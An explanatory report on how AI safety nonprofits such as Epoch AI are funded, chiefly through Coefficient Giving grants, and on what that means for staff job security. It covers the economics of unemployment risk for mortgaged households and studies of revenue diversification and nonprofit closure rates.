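# Funding concentration and job insecurity at AI safety nonprofits

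## How AI safety nonprofits are paid for, and what a job there rests on

AI safety nonprofits are charities and similar organizations that work on reducing risks from advanced AI and are not part of AI companies, universities or government. Some run experiments on AI models, some study policy, and others train newcomers or publish data. They sell little, and most depend on grants. A small number of very rich people supply most of the grant money.

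Many AI safety nonprofits would like to hire more people who have several years of paid machine-learning or engineering experience and could earn a market salary elsewhere. Such people seldom come, and a common explanation is that the jobs look too risky to anyone with a mortgage and a family. Whether that is right depends partly on how these jobs are funded, which is easiest to see by following one salary from the donor to the employee.

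### From donor to payroll

Most of the money that pays a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the progress of AI, comes from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking body, finds and investigates organisations and recommends how much to give them. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it announced the new name and said it was advising a growing range of other donors too (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page listed Good Ventures, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders suggest where the money goes) and Open Philanthropy's affiliates as sources of grant payments.

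In 2026 two grantmakers at Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). A typical Coefficient grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator, though a grant this large may well need more. Epoch's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million received from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million, so this is probably the first yearly instalment. Epoch's managers budget the money for staff, computing and rent, and a researcher's pay comes out of that budget each month.

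The researcher's contract is with Epoch, not Coefficient, so three years of funding for Epoch doesn't guarantee anyone on its staff three years of work. A job can also continue after a grant runs out if the employer has other money, but Epoch has little from other donors. About 96% of the money on its donor list came from Coefficient, although the list leaves out small gifts and income from contracts with companies such as Google DeepMind.

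So when the three years are up, much will depend on renewal, a funder's decision to give a new grant when the old one ends. Funders have no general duty to renew. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide whose publisher also gets most of its money from Coefficient, warns future grantmakers that people might lose their jobs when a funder declines. It also relays stories of grantees who were shocked by a refusal because they hadn't realized the grantmaker was unhappy with their work, and a director in that position could hardly have warned the staff.

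### Money in the bank that cannot pay a salary

An organisation can spend an unrestricted grant, often labelled "general support", on anything within its mission, but it can spend a restricted grant only on a purpose the donor has named. Most of Epoch's money from Coefficient is general support, but $600,000 received in July 2026 was for computing, and $2.74 million in March was for a public tracker of data centres. Grantmakers can also promise further money if the grantee reaches certain milestones, as 80,000 Hours describes. An organisation can therefore hold millions of dollars and still be unable to pay a team whose own grant has ended.

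Runway is the number of months an organisation's usable cash will last at its current rate of spending. An organisation with $3 million that spends $250,000 a month has twelve months of runway. If it hires until it spends $375,000 a month, it has eight. Runway therefore depends on plans as much as on cash, and growth shortens it until new money arrives. Forethought, a small research nonprofit, reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it had money until mid-December 2026 on its baseline budget. It asked donors for $3.9 million so that it could spend faster and still last until June 2027.

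A reserve is narrower than runway because it includes only the unrestricted money that the board sets aside for emergencies. Donor-restricted funds don't count towards it, according to *How much should my nonprofit have in its operating reserve?*, by the accounting firm KLR. Kendeda Fund's *Operating Reserves for Organizational Resilience* cites a minimum reserve of three months' expenses, Candid's *How much should my nonprofit have in its operating reserve?* gives three to six months as a common goal, and KLR prefers six or more. Candid adds that reserves are for timing problems, such as a late payment, not a lasting loss of income. Three months of reserves would cover salaries while a grant renewal was delayed. If the main funder left for good, the same reserves would pay for an orderly closure and perhaps little else.

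### The other funders

Coefficient is by far the largest funder, with over $1 billion in AI safety commitments planned for 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which a panel of evaluators recommends grants and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides the money. SFF expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, supports some safety research, much of it at universities. Longview Philanthropy advises other wealthy donors and makes some grants itself. The FTX Future Fund, backed by the owners of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February 2022 and closed when the exchange went bankrupt that November.

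Individuals and very young projects long relied on the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which raised money from donors and larger funders. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* counts more than 820 LTFF grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total. The fund's managers closed it in August 2026, although it had not run out of money. According to *Closing the LTFF*, they had other work they thought more valuable, and some grants, including those to individuals, created legal difficulties for the charity housing the fund. Its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typically gives grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

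Some nonprofits get money from several of these sources at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research and field-building organisation.

### When the employer on the payslip is someone else

Setting up a charity takes time and money, and some donors can give only to registered charities. Many small projects therefore use fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives grants on a project's behalf. The sponsor handles tax filings and financial reports, and sometimes payroll and insurance, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025).

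Under the form of sponsorship that AI safety projects commonly use, the project legally becomes part of the sponsor. Ashgro, a sponsor that specialises in AI safety, hires the project's leader as its own employee and typically keeps 5–10% of the project's revenue, according to its *FAQs*. Another sponsor, described in Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, also hires staff and manages their benefits. In the grant list in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the "receiving charity" often has a different name from the project. For example, money for AI Safety Camp, a training programme, went to Ashgro.

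Staff at a fiscally sponsored project are paid through a larger and steadier organisation, but their salaries ordinarily depend on money the project raises itself, and stop when that money runs out. The sponsor sells administrative services, although *How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship* notes that it also has final control over the project's assets.

### Employees, fellows and independent researchers

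"A job in AI safety" can mean at least three positions with different risks. A nonprofit employee usually has a salary with no set end date. A fixed-term fellow has a stipend and a place on a programme. An independent researcher lives on a personal grant and has no employer.

The MATS fellowship, for example, pairs people entering the field with senior researchers in Berkeley and London. It pays $1,600 a week for 12 weeks and covers travel, housing and weekday meals, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. MATS describes the payment as a private grant to an individual and leaves any tax to the fellow. Over 80% of fellows then get an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

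Employers in the United States generally don't have to give notice of dismissal unless a contract or union agreement requires it, according to Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025). The main federal wage law doesn't require notice either, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009). The main exception is the WARN Act. It requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' warning of a closure or mass layoff that affects at least 50 people at one site, according to the Department's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*. Few AI safety nonprofits are that big. Some states have their own rules, but under federal law a nonprofit with 30 staff can dismiss all of them without notice. In practice, staff depend on a manager to tell them how long the money will last.

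Fellows and independent researchers know from the start when their funding will end. If a funder has paid a one-year grant in advance, the researcher's income may be more secure than an employee's for that year, but the researcher needs new funding once it ends.

**Unemployment insurance** replaces part of a laid-off employee's wages for a limited time. Charities don't pay the federal unemployment tax, according to the IRS, but state systems still cover many of their workers. States often exempt the smallest charities. The Missouri Department of Labor requires a charity to join once it has four or more workers in 20 different weeks of a year, and the North Carolina Center for Nonprofits' *Unemployment Laws and Nonprofits* describes a similar exemption for those with fewer than four. Staff at a new three-person nonprofit may therefore have no coverage. Under a fiscal sponsor they probably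 would, since they would count among the sponsor's employees. Fellows on stipends and independent researchers usually can't claim benefits, because they earn no wages from an employer.

**Health insurance and retirement accounts.** Most working-age Americans with private health insurance get it through an employer, which pays much of the premium. Federal law doesn't require employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff to offer it. Workers laid off by an employer with 20 or more staff can usually stay on its group plan for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay the whole premium. An employer may also contribute to a retirement account, and the worker keeps any vested balance when the job ends.

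Fellowships differ in the benefits they offer. The MATS FAQ doesn't list health insurance or a retirement plan among the support it describes. Anthropic pays fellows on its four-month programme $3,850 a week and gives them access to benefits, although it said when it launched the programme in 2024 that fellows would not officially be employees.

Independent researchers buy their own health insurance and open their own retirement accounts. Those whose grants count as self-employment income also pay both the worker's and the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes. On $50,000, they pay about $7,100, while an employee with the same salary pays about $3,800. An income-tax deduction offsets part of the difference. Researchers can avoid some of this by taking the grant through a fiscal sponsor and becoming its employee. Ashgro, one such sponsor, lists independent researchers with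 grants among the people it suits. The sponsor may provide benefits, but it charges a fee, and the arrangement doesn't extend the grant.

### The explanation in five links

Some funders already believe a version of this explanation. The Transformative AI Fund argues in its launch post that most people considering founding an organisation must weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and that applicants who can't get money in time may take a secure job instead. The post gives no figures, and it is about founders rather than employees. For experienced practitioners who might take a job, the explanation has five steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

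1. The money comes from few sources. Grant databases and nonprofits' donor lists can settle this almost by arithmetic, apart from the grants that funders keep private.
2. The grants are short. The same records often give a grant's length, but a one-year grant means little until one also knows whether the funder renewed it.
3. Jobs therefore end, or come close to ending. The histories of single organisations bear on this, as does the collapse of the FTX Future Fund. So does research on whether nonprofits in general fail more often when they have few funders.
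4. Experienced practitioners see this. Funding records can't show what outsiders believe about a job. Surveys and interviews can, provided they reach people outside the field.
5. It stops them applying. Economic research on job risk gives some idea of how strongly a household should react. The rest has to come from practitioners and employers, and the most useful witnesses, people who considered a job and never applied, are the hardest to find.

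Some of these claims could be true and others false. Practitioners might avoid fairly secure jobs because they have heard about short grants but not about renewals. Or the jobs might be as insecure as they look, but people turn them down over pay, location or doubts about the research. These explanations will probably become harder to tell apart, because Coefficient is encouraging its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries and has also recommended two years of funding for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and three for Epoch. If more experienced engineers apply to such places in 2027, it won't be clear from the increase alone whether they wanted the security or the pay.

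## What job risk costs a household with a mortgage: the economics

Economists call the extra pay that draws people into a risky or unpleasant job a compensating wage differential. If two jobs need the same skills and one is more likely to end, workers will choose the safer one at equal pay, so the employer with the riskier job has to offer more. Adam Smith made this argument in 1776 about masons and bricklayers, who couldn't work in frost or rain. Their wages had to cover their living costs on idle days and, Smith thought, make up for the anxiety of such uncertain work.

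AI safety nonprofits don't fit the pattern. They generally pay experienced practitioners less than AI companies do, so someone who moves from a company to a nonprofit tends to give up both pay and security. The remaining questions are how much the insecurity costs a household and whether the household would notice that cost beside the pay cut.

### Do risky jobs pay more?

Employers sometimes pay more for jobs with a higher risk of unemployment. Abowd and Ashenfelter (1981), in *Anticipated Unemployment, Temporary Layoffs, and Compensating Wage Differentials*, used a survey that followed American households from 1967 to 1975. They predicted each man's unemployment in the coming year from his own past layoffs and those in his industry and the whole economy. Men with worse prospects earned more per hour, with an average premium of 3.8%. In the car industry the premium reached 14% in 1974, while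 in two professional-service industries it stayed between about 1% and 3.4%. Of the 3.8% average, 0.6 points compensated men for the work they could expect to lose and 3.2 points for the uncertainty about how much they would lose.

These numbers are shaky. When Abowd and Ashenfelter calculated hourly pay from annual earnings instead of using the wage people reported, the average premium rose to 7%. Their model also implied that unemployment benefits replaced about 250% of lost wages, which they concede is too high. The sample consisted of white male household heads who had been with the same employer for nine years on average. Many of their layoffs were temporary and they could return to their old jobs, unlike people who lose their jobs when a grant ends.

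Studies of more precarious work also find a wage premium, though it doesn't always fully compensate for the risk of unemployment. Moretti (2000) estimated the premium for seasonal farm jobs at 15.5% of the average wage. In Egypt, casual construction workers earned 7.5 pounds a day in 1987, compared with 5.5 for manufacturing workers, but Assaad and Tunali (2002), in *Wage Formation and Recurrent Unemployment*, estimate that the higher wage made up for only part of the construction workers' unemployment risk.

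Unemployment benefits reduce the extra pay a worker needs to accept the risk of losing a job. Topel (1984), in *Equilibrium Earnings, Turnover, and Unemployment*, therefore controlled for benefits when estimating the effect of unemployment risk on wages. He used pooled data from the US Current Population Surveys of 1977–80, according to Anderson, in *Compensating wage differentials and the optimal provision of unemployment insurance*. If benefits substitute for this extra pay, wages should fall when benefits become more generous. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, examined four large benefit reforms in Austria and found that the wages of people in work hardly changed.

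In many labour markets, less secure jobs pay less. *Unemployment Risk and Wage Differentials* (Pinheiro and Visschers, 2013) shows that this can happen when workers have to search for jobs, even if all workers are identical and employers differ only in job security. Low pay at a nonprofit therefore doesn't show that its staff are indifferent to risk, so economists have to ask people what they would give up for security.

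### What people say they would give up

In *Pay Beliefs and the Amenity-Pay Tradeoff*, Andresen, Bhuller and Løvgren (2026) had about 1,000 students in Oslo each make 20 choices between two imaginary jobs. The jobs differed in pay, commuting time, shift work, flexibility, working from home and whether the contract was permanent. On average, the students would have given up 23.3% of their pay for a permanent contract.

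An earlier experiment, with 247 undergraduates at New York University in 2012, varied the yearly chance of losing the job. The students imagined themselves at 30 and estimated how likely they were to take each of three offers. On average, they wanted about 2.8% more pay to accept one extra percentage point of risk. The women wanted 4% and the men 0.6%, and the men's figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That difference may not hold elsewhere, since *Preferences for work arrangements* found that job security was the most important feature of an offer for both sexes in a German sample.

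On a salary of $180,000, 23.3% is about $42,000, ten percentage points of risk at the New York rate is roughly $50,000, and the 3.8% premium from American wages is under $7,000. Part of the gap is probably real, since losing a job can do harm beyond a few missed paychecks. But students choosing between hypothetical jobs give up no real money, and the New York figure comes from small differences in risk that may not scale up to ten points.

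The Oslo students also misjudged real jobs, expecting a permanent post to pay 8.5% more than an otherwise identical temporary one when the true difference was about 2.2%. Showing them actual starting salaries for similar jobs raised their pay estimates overall but didn't weaken this belief. People who assume secure jobs also pay much better have little reason to look closely at an insecure one.

### What a mortgage adds

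Neither experiment tested people with mortgages. *Consumption Commitments and Risk Preferences* (Chetty and Szeidl, 2007) provides the standard theory of how fixed costs affect attitudes to risk. A commitment is spending that is expensive to change, such as housing. After a moderate loss of income, a family won't sell its home, because selling and moving would cost too much, so it has to take the whole cut from food, travel and other spending. After a very large loss, moving becomes worthwhile and the family can cut its housing costs too. Commitments therefore make people more averse to moderate risks, but not necessarily to very large ones.

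Suppose a household has one salary of $180,000 a year, fixed costs of $90,000 a year and no savings. Each year it faces a 10% chance of a four-month gap in pay, which would cost it $60,000, leaving aside tax and unemployment benefits for now. The expected loss is $6,000 a year, but a household that dislikes risk would accept a somewhat larger certain loss to avoid the gamble. How much larger depends on how much worse each further cut in spending feels. Economists commonly assume logarithmic utility, which means that halving a household's spending hurts it equally whether it starts rich or poor.

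If the household can adjust all its spending, that spending falls from $180,000 to $120,000 in a bad year. Its average utility is then 0.9 × ln(180,000) + 0.1 × ln(120,000), the same as if it spent about $172,800 for certain. It would therefore give up about $7,200 to avoid the risk.

If the household can't cut its fixed costs, the whole loss falls on the other $90,000, which drops to $30,000. The average is then 0.9 × ln(90,000) + 0.1 × ln(30,000), which is the logarithm of about $80,600. The certain loss rises to about $9,400, or 5.2% of salary. In this example, the mortgage and other fixed costs add about $2,200 a year to the cost of the risk.

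Economists measure caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. Fixed costs multiply this coefficient by total spending divided by adjustable spending, which here is $180,000 / $90,000, or 2. A more cautious household, with a coefficient of 2 before that multiplication, would accept a guaranteed loss of $15,000 to avoid the risk.

The length of the gap matters more than anything else in the calculation. With the chance held at 10% a year and logarithmic utility:

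| Length of gap | Expected yearly loss | Certain loss accepted, all spending adjustable | Certain loss accepted, $90,000 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $3,000 | $3,300 | $3,600 |
| 3 months | $4,500 | $5,100 | $6,000 |
| 4 months | $6,000 | $7,200 | $9,400 |
| 5 months | $7,500 | $9,400 | $14,800 |
| 6 months | $9,000 | $12,100 | formula breaks down |

At six months the remaining pay only just covers the fixed costs, leaving nothing for food. In reality the household would borrow, miss payments or sell the house. By Anderson's figures, the average American spell of unemployment in 1980–87 lasted 15.3 weeks, so assuming four months isn't extreme.

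Wages show some sign of the same pattern. Hamermesh and Wolfe (1986), in *Compensating Wage Differentials and the Duration of Wage Loss*, separated how often workers lose pay from how long each loss lasts. They found that nearly all the extra pay for cyclical unemployment was associated with longer losses, especially those beyond the 26 weeks that benefits usually covered. The household above would accept a certain loss of only $7,000 to avoid a 20% chance of a two-month gap, less than it would accept to avoid a 10% chance of a four-month gap, even though both risks have the same expected cost.

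Theorists don't all agree that commitments work this way. *Consumption, Commitments and Preferences for Risk* argues that workers with commitments may prefer to have their unemployment risk concentrated in a few bad outcomes. That makes sense if a family that has already sold its house has less to lose from a longer gap. *Preferences for Risk in a Dynamic Model with Consumption Commitments* (Vereshchagina, 2007) shows that commitments can reduce risk aversion in a model with many periods. The extra $2,200 is a reasonable estimate for a family that will keep its house through a four-month gap, but it shouldn't be applied far beyond that case.

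### Savings, benefits and a second salary

If the household has $30,000 in savings, it can spend that during the gap and rebuild the fund at $6,000 a year for five years. The certain loss it would accept then falls from $9,400 to about $6,500. Another $30,000, rebuilt over the same five years, would lower it only to about $6,200. The first two months of savings account for most of the reduction because they prevent the deepest spending cuts.

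Unemployment benefits help in the same way, although benefit ceilings are low compared with an engineer's salary. If benefits pay $8,000 over the four months, and the gap has a 10% chance of happening, they are worth $800 a year on average. But because the money arrives when the household is poorest, it reduces the acceptable loss by about $1,900. Independent researchers on grants are at a disadvantage because they usually can't claim benefits.

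A partner's salary helps only if the couple haven't already committed it, so two-income families can be as exposed as families with one income. If the partner earns $90,000 and fixed costs stay the same, the price of the risk falls to $7,200. If the couple have used the second salary for a larger house and childcare, raising fixed costs to $180,000, the price goes back up to $9,400.

### A 10% risk, year after year

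A 10% risk of losing a grant compounds when the grant has to be renewed every year. An organisation on one-year grants needs five renewals in a row to operate for six years. If each renewal has a 90% chance, the chance of getting all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With three-year grants, the organisation needs only one renewal, so at the same rate its chance is 90%.

In practice, a good first year may improve the odds of a second grant, and a funder that changes its strategy may drop many grantees at once. Also, not every refusal leads to a job loss.

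Companies lay people off too. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, layoffs and discharges ran at roughly 1% of jobs a month in 2023–25. The rate in the information sector, which includes much of the software industry, was usually close to that. Professional and business services were closer to 2%, partly because the sector includes temporary staffing agencies. Taken at face value, 1% a month means about an 11% chance of at least one layoff in a year, slightly higher than at the nonprofit in the example.

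That comparison understates how much riskier the nonprofit job is. Some people lose several short-lived jobs in a year, and the survey counts each loss, so an engineer with years at one company probably faces a much lower risk than the average suggests. If the true figure were 5%, the household would pay about $4,800 a year to eliminate the risk in its company job. Moving to the nonprofit at the same salary would raise that amount to about $9,400, and only the increase of about $4,600 should count against the nonprofit.

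### Beside the pay gap

Fellowships allow an unusually clean comparison of pay because they are short everywhere. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, which would come to about $200,000 over a full year. MATS pays $7,680 a month during its extensions, which would come to about $92,000. Job security can't explain much of that $108,000 difference, since both positions end within a year or so. But fellows are entering the field, and experienced practitioners face different gaps, which vary by employer.

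A practitioner who could earn $250,000 at a company or $180,000 at a nonprofit would give up $70,000 in pay by choosing the nonprofit. That is more than seven times the $9,400 the household would pay to escape the risk, and more than the $42,000 implied by the Oslo experiment. Even if the four-month gap came every year, the household would lose only $60,000 in pay. On these numbers, the risk would change the choice only if the nonprofit's offer were within about $10,000 of the company's.

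The two costs aren't independent, however, because a pay cut makes the remaining risk harder to bear. On a $250,000 salary, the same 10% chance of a four-month gap has an expected cost of $8,300 and a price of about $11,300, which is 36% higher. On a $180,000 salary, the price is 56% above the expected cost, because the lower salary leaves less money after fixed costs.

The risk costs more if the family chose its house while earning the company salary. Suppose fixed costs take half of that $250,000, or $125,000. The nonprofit's pay would leave $55,000 after those costs, which is less than the $60,000 lost in a four-month gap. Without savings, the family couldn't pay its fixed bills in a bad year, let alone buy food. This is the strongest case for the common explanation, and it applies to exactly the people that explanation describes. But if the family has $60,000 saved and the same five years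 to rebuild it, the price of the risk again falls, to about $6,400. Many engineers who have worked at large technology companies could probably save that much before they move. For them, the pay cut would remain the larger obstacle.

### Are marketable skills the real security?

A common reply to worries about grant funding is that almost no American job is secure and the only real protection is being employable. If the money runs out, a good engineer can go back to the kind of job they had before. In the household example, someone who finds work in two months would pay $3,600 to avoid the risk, compared with $9,400 for someone who takes four months, so being employable could remove most of the cost.

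Skills help a worker who loses a job only if other employers want them. Assaad and Tunali found no sign that unskilled labourers in Egypt received the premium that craftsmen did. They suggest that employers could replace labourers easily, and that labourers could find other work, such as loading trucks, when building stopped. Craftsmen had spent years learning a single trade. By contrast, Averett, Bodenhorn and Staisiunas (2005), in *Unemployment Risk and Compensating Differentials in New Jersey Manufacturing*, found that low-skilled workers in the 1880s, before unemployment insurance existed, got larger premiums for unexpected unemployment than skilled ones. An engineer who builds training systems at a nonprofit can probably take that experience to many companies, but someone who spends five years on a narrow theoretical problem may find fewer employers who want theirs.

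How the job ends also matters. Gibbons and Katz (1989), in *Layoffs and Lemons*, compared Americans who were laid off with those whose whole plant had closed. When a company can choose whom to lay off, other employers may assume that it kept its best people. The evidence on later wages and time out of work fitted that idea, most clearly where employers had the most freedom to choose whom to lay off. By analogy, staff whose nonprofit closes after losing its main funder should carry little stigma. A researcher whose personal grant isn't renewed may carry more, because the refusal looks like a judgment of that researcher.

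The reply is harder to rely on in 2026 because AI coding agents now do work that companies used to hire engineers to do. If that lengthens job searches from four months to five, the household's price rises from $9,400 to $14,800. But the same change threatens jobs at companies, so it doesn't automatically favour staying there. If company layoffs become more common while nonprofit funding holds steady, the nonprofit could become the safer employer. Experience in testing and overseeing AI systems may also be more marketable than ordinary software experience, but the job market is changing fast, so an engineer with a mortgage would be taking a risk by relying on that.

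Marketable skills protect an engineer's income better than they protect a career in AI safety. Someone who returns to a technology company after a grant ends can keep paying the mortgage, but may have to give up the research they took a pay cut to do. For practitioners who care about the work itself, this is a further loss that the sums above don't include.

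## Does relying on few funders make nonprofits fail? Studies of the wider sector

The household example assumed a 10% yearly chance of losing a job. Whether nonprofit staff face that much risk, and whether having few funders adds to it, depends on how organisations fare when funders leave. Researchers have studied this using the tax returns of several hundred thousand American charities, most of them very different from AI safety nonprofits.

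### One funder or five

Suppose a nonprofit gets all its money from one funder, and each year there is a 10% chance that the funder leaves and nobody replaces it. The nonprofit then has a 10% chance of losing its whole income.

Now suppose it has five funders of equal size, each with a 10% chance of leaving, who decide independently. It loses most of its income only if at least three leave in the same year. There are ten ways to pick three funders out of five, so the chance of losing exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the chances of losing four or five brings the total to about 0.9%. However, the chance of losing at least one funder is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

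The 0.9% figure holds only if the funders are independent. Funders are correlated if they tend to leave together, perhaps because they follow one another's judgement, take the same advice or get their money from the same fortune. If all five always leave together, the risk returns to 10%. In a middle case, there is a 5% chance each year of an event that drives all five away, and each funder has enough separate risk of leaving to bring its total to 10%.

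| Funders | Chance of losing most income | Chance of losing at least one funder |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Five, independent | 0.9% | 41% |
| Five, half the risk shared | 5.1% | 28% |
| Five, always leaving together | 10% | 10% |

Even a 2% chance that funders leave together raises the risk of losing most income from 0.9% to about 2.5%. In a University of Georgia dissertation, Choi found a similar effect in nonprofits' real accounts. Having several types of revenue made their income steadier in normal times, but less so in the 2008 recession, which hit many sources at once.

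The average loss is the same in every row of the table, 10% of income a year. If a nonprofit cut its staff in proportion to its income, each employee would have a 10% chance of losing their job whether the nonprofit had one funder or five.

If one of a nonprofit's five funders leaves, a three-month reserve has to cover only a fifth of the budget, so it lasts 15 months, which may be long enough to find another funder. Without reserves, the nonprofit might have to lay someone off in two years out of five.

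### Counting types of revenue instead of funders

Most of the research uses Form 990, the annual return that American charities file with the IRS. In 1991 the economists Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed four warning signs that a financial shock would force a charity to cut its services: low net assets, few sources of revenue, thin margins and low administrative costs, which leave little that is easy to cut. Later tests found that these signs predicted distress poorly, but one of the measures became widely used.

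That measure is the Herfindahl index, which economists also use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of each source's share of revenue. A nonprofit with one source scores 1, and one with five equal sources scores 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. Many studies reverse and rescale the index so that 0 means a single source and 1 means an even spread.

The result depends on what counts as a source. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) compares an organisation with revenues of $1, $49 and $50 to one with revenues of $25, $25 and $50. They score 0.49 and 0.375 when each stream is counted separately, but both score 0.5 if a researcher merges the first two streams.

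These studies count types of revenue, not funders, which seriously limits what they can show about AI safety nonprofits. A typical measure has four types: contributions, service fees, investment income and everything else. A nonprofit funded entirely by one foundation and one funded equally by five both count as completely concentrated. Even the most detailed measure Chikoto and colleagues tested, with 13 types, puts foundations and individual donors in the same category. So none of these studies directly tests the arithmetic in the table.

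### Steadier income and slightly fewer closures

*Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009) found that nonprofits have steadier revenue when they rely more equally on donations, earnings and investments, and less steady revenue when they rely mainly on contributions. The study covered almost 300,000 nonprofits from 1991 to 2003, and an organisation's size mattered more than its mix of revenue, according to *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

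Chikoto and colleagues measured volatility in the same way, as the gap between a nonprofit's actual revenue and what its own history and the general trend would predict. They found no link between diversification and volatility among 103,701 nonprofits, using any of four versions of the index. This may be partly because their test covered only one year, 2003.

They did agree with Carroll and Stater about donations and size. Volatility was about 12% higher at nonprofits that got more than half their revenue from donations, and a doubling of spending was associated with about 9% lower volatility, other things equal. The average gap between actual and expected revenue was 2.1%, measured on the logarithm of revenue. For a nonprofit expecting $1 million, that means a shortfall of about $250,000 or a surplus of about $340,000. Swings of that size seem to be ordinary in the sector, and most nonprofits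 survive them.

The best evidence on survival comes from *How Do Nonprofits Fail?* (Lu, Shon and Zhang, 2019), which followed 272,729 American charities between 2005 and 2015. It counted a charity as dissolved if it stopped filing returns for three years, lost its tax exemption and never got it back. By that test, 9,663 charities dissolved, or about 0.7% a year on average. Charities whose revenue was spread evenly across four types had a yearly closure rate about 40% lower than otherwise similar charities with only one type.

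That is a large relative difference but a small absolute one, a drop in the closure rate from roughly 0.8% a year to 0.5%. The relationship may not be causal, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A well-run charity probably finds it easier both to stay open and to attract new kinds of funding.

The closure rate is uncertain. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 2.14% a year for 1989–2000, three times their own figure. *Life, Death, and Zombies*, which compares eight cases, argues that much of what researchers know about nonprofit closure rests on inconsistent definitions. Still, both rates are far below the 10% in the household example. Younger and smaller charities close more often, but the average charity in Lu and colleagues' sample was 23 years old.

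Earlier studies have produced mixed results on whether diversifying income helps nonprofits survive. Lu and colleagues list two, one of them from Montreal, in which organisations with more sources of income survived better. In another study, diversification helped predict closure for only some types of arts organisation. A study of community groups found no significant long-term advantage from diversification.

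Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, appeared in 2019. Hung and Hager, who wrote one of them, explain in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* that diversification sometimes helps, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm. One reason is that studies define "financial health" differently, as revenue, growth, assets, margins or survival. The other meta-analysis, Lu, Lin and Wang's *Does a More Diversified Revenue Structure Lead to Greater Financial Capacity*, therefore treats capacity and vulnerability as separate outcomes. In the survival study, Jiahuan Lu and his co-authors summarized the literature as showing that diversification tends to make finances more stable but slows growth.

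Results also vary with the kind of nonprofit. *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa?* (Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues, 2017) found that organisations with four or more types of revenue were 87% less likely to be financially vulnerable than those with one. But *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, which used the accounts of 11,335 American organisations from 2003 to 2020, found that diversification was associated with worse financial health.

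Park, Shon and Lu's *Predicting Organizational Mortality* found that solvency and healthy margins made dissolution less likely, but liquidity, the ability to pay bills in the short term, did not. Cash may delay a closure without preventing it, which would still help staff by giving them longer to look for another job.

### Growing on one kind of money

The largest young nonprofits mostly avoided diversifying their funding, which seems odd if diversification is even mildly protective. *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Perreault, 2007) identified 144 American nonprofits, excluding hospitals and colleges, that were founded since 1970 and had reached $50 million a year in revenue. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90% had one dominant type of funding, which supplied just over 90% of their money on average. Foundations were the dominant source for only two.

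In 2024 Bridgespan, the consultancy behind that study, repeated it in SSIR for nonprofits founded since 1990. This time it found 297, and again over 90% had a dominant type of funding. Large gifts from foundations and individuals were now the main type of funding for 33 of them. Ten years earlier, 28 of the 33 had already existed, and all but one of these 28 had relied mainly on such gifts. So a nonprofit can rely on philanthropy for a decade and become large, although Bridgespan warns that such organisations are vulnerable without multi-year commitments.

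Both studies looked only at successful nonprofits, so they would have missed any that relied on one type of funding and collapsed. Chikoto and colleagues used a much broader sample and also found that nonprofits with concentrated income grew faster. On their most detailed index, revenue at nonprofits with fully diversified income grew about 7 percentage points less over five years than at those with a single source, compared with median growth of 25%. Among nonprofits that had several kinds of donation but little other variety, the difference was 16 points. When the index included only three or four types of revenue, the link between concentration and growth disappeared in the full sample. Their method also left out nonprofits that failed, because calculating growth required accounts from both 1998 and 2003.

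Concentration can speed up growth and still be risky. Each type of funding takes different skills, such as compliance for government contracts and marketing for small donations, so an organisation that concentrates on one type can get very good at it. Every new source also takes staff time for applications and reports. Hung and Hager add that donors may hold back if they think a charity already has plenty of money, which could be a problem for a small nonprofit that has just announced a large grant.

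The large nonprofits also spread their risk by getting their main type of funding from several sources. Youth Villages, which helps troubled young people, got over 90% of its money from state contracts, but these came from several departments in several states. Population Services International, a global health organisation, once got more than 90% of its roughly $4 million revenue from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). By the time its revenue passed $200 million, it also had money from the German, British and Dutch governments and the United Nations. When the US government closed USAID in 2025, any nonprofit that still relied on the agency alone lost its main source of funding.

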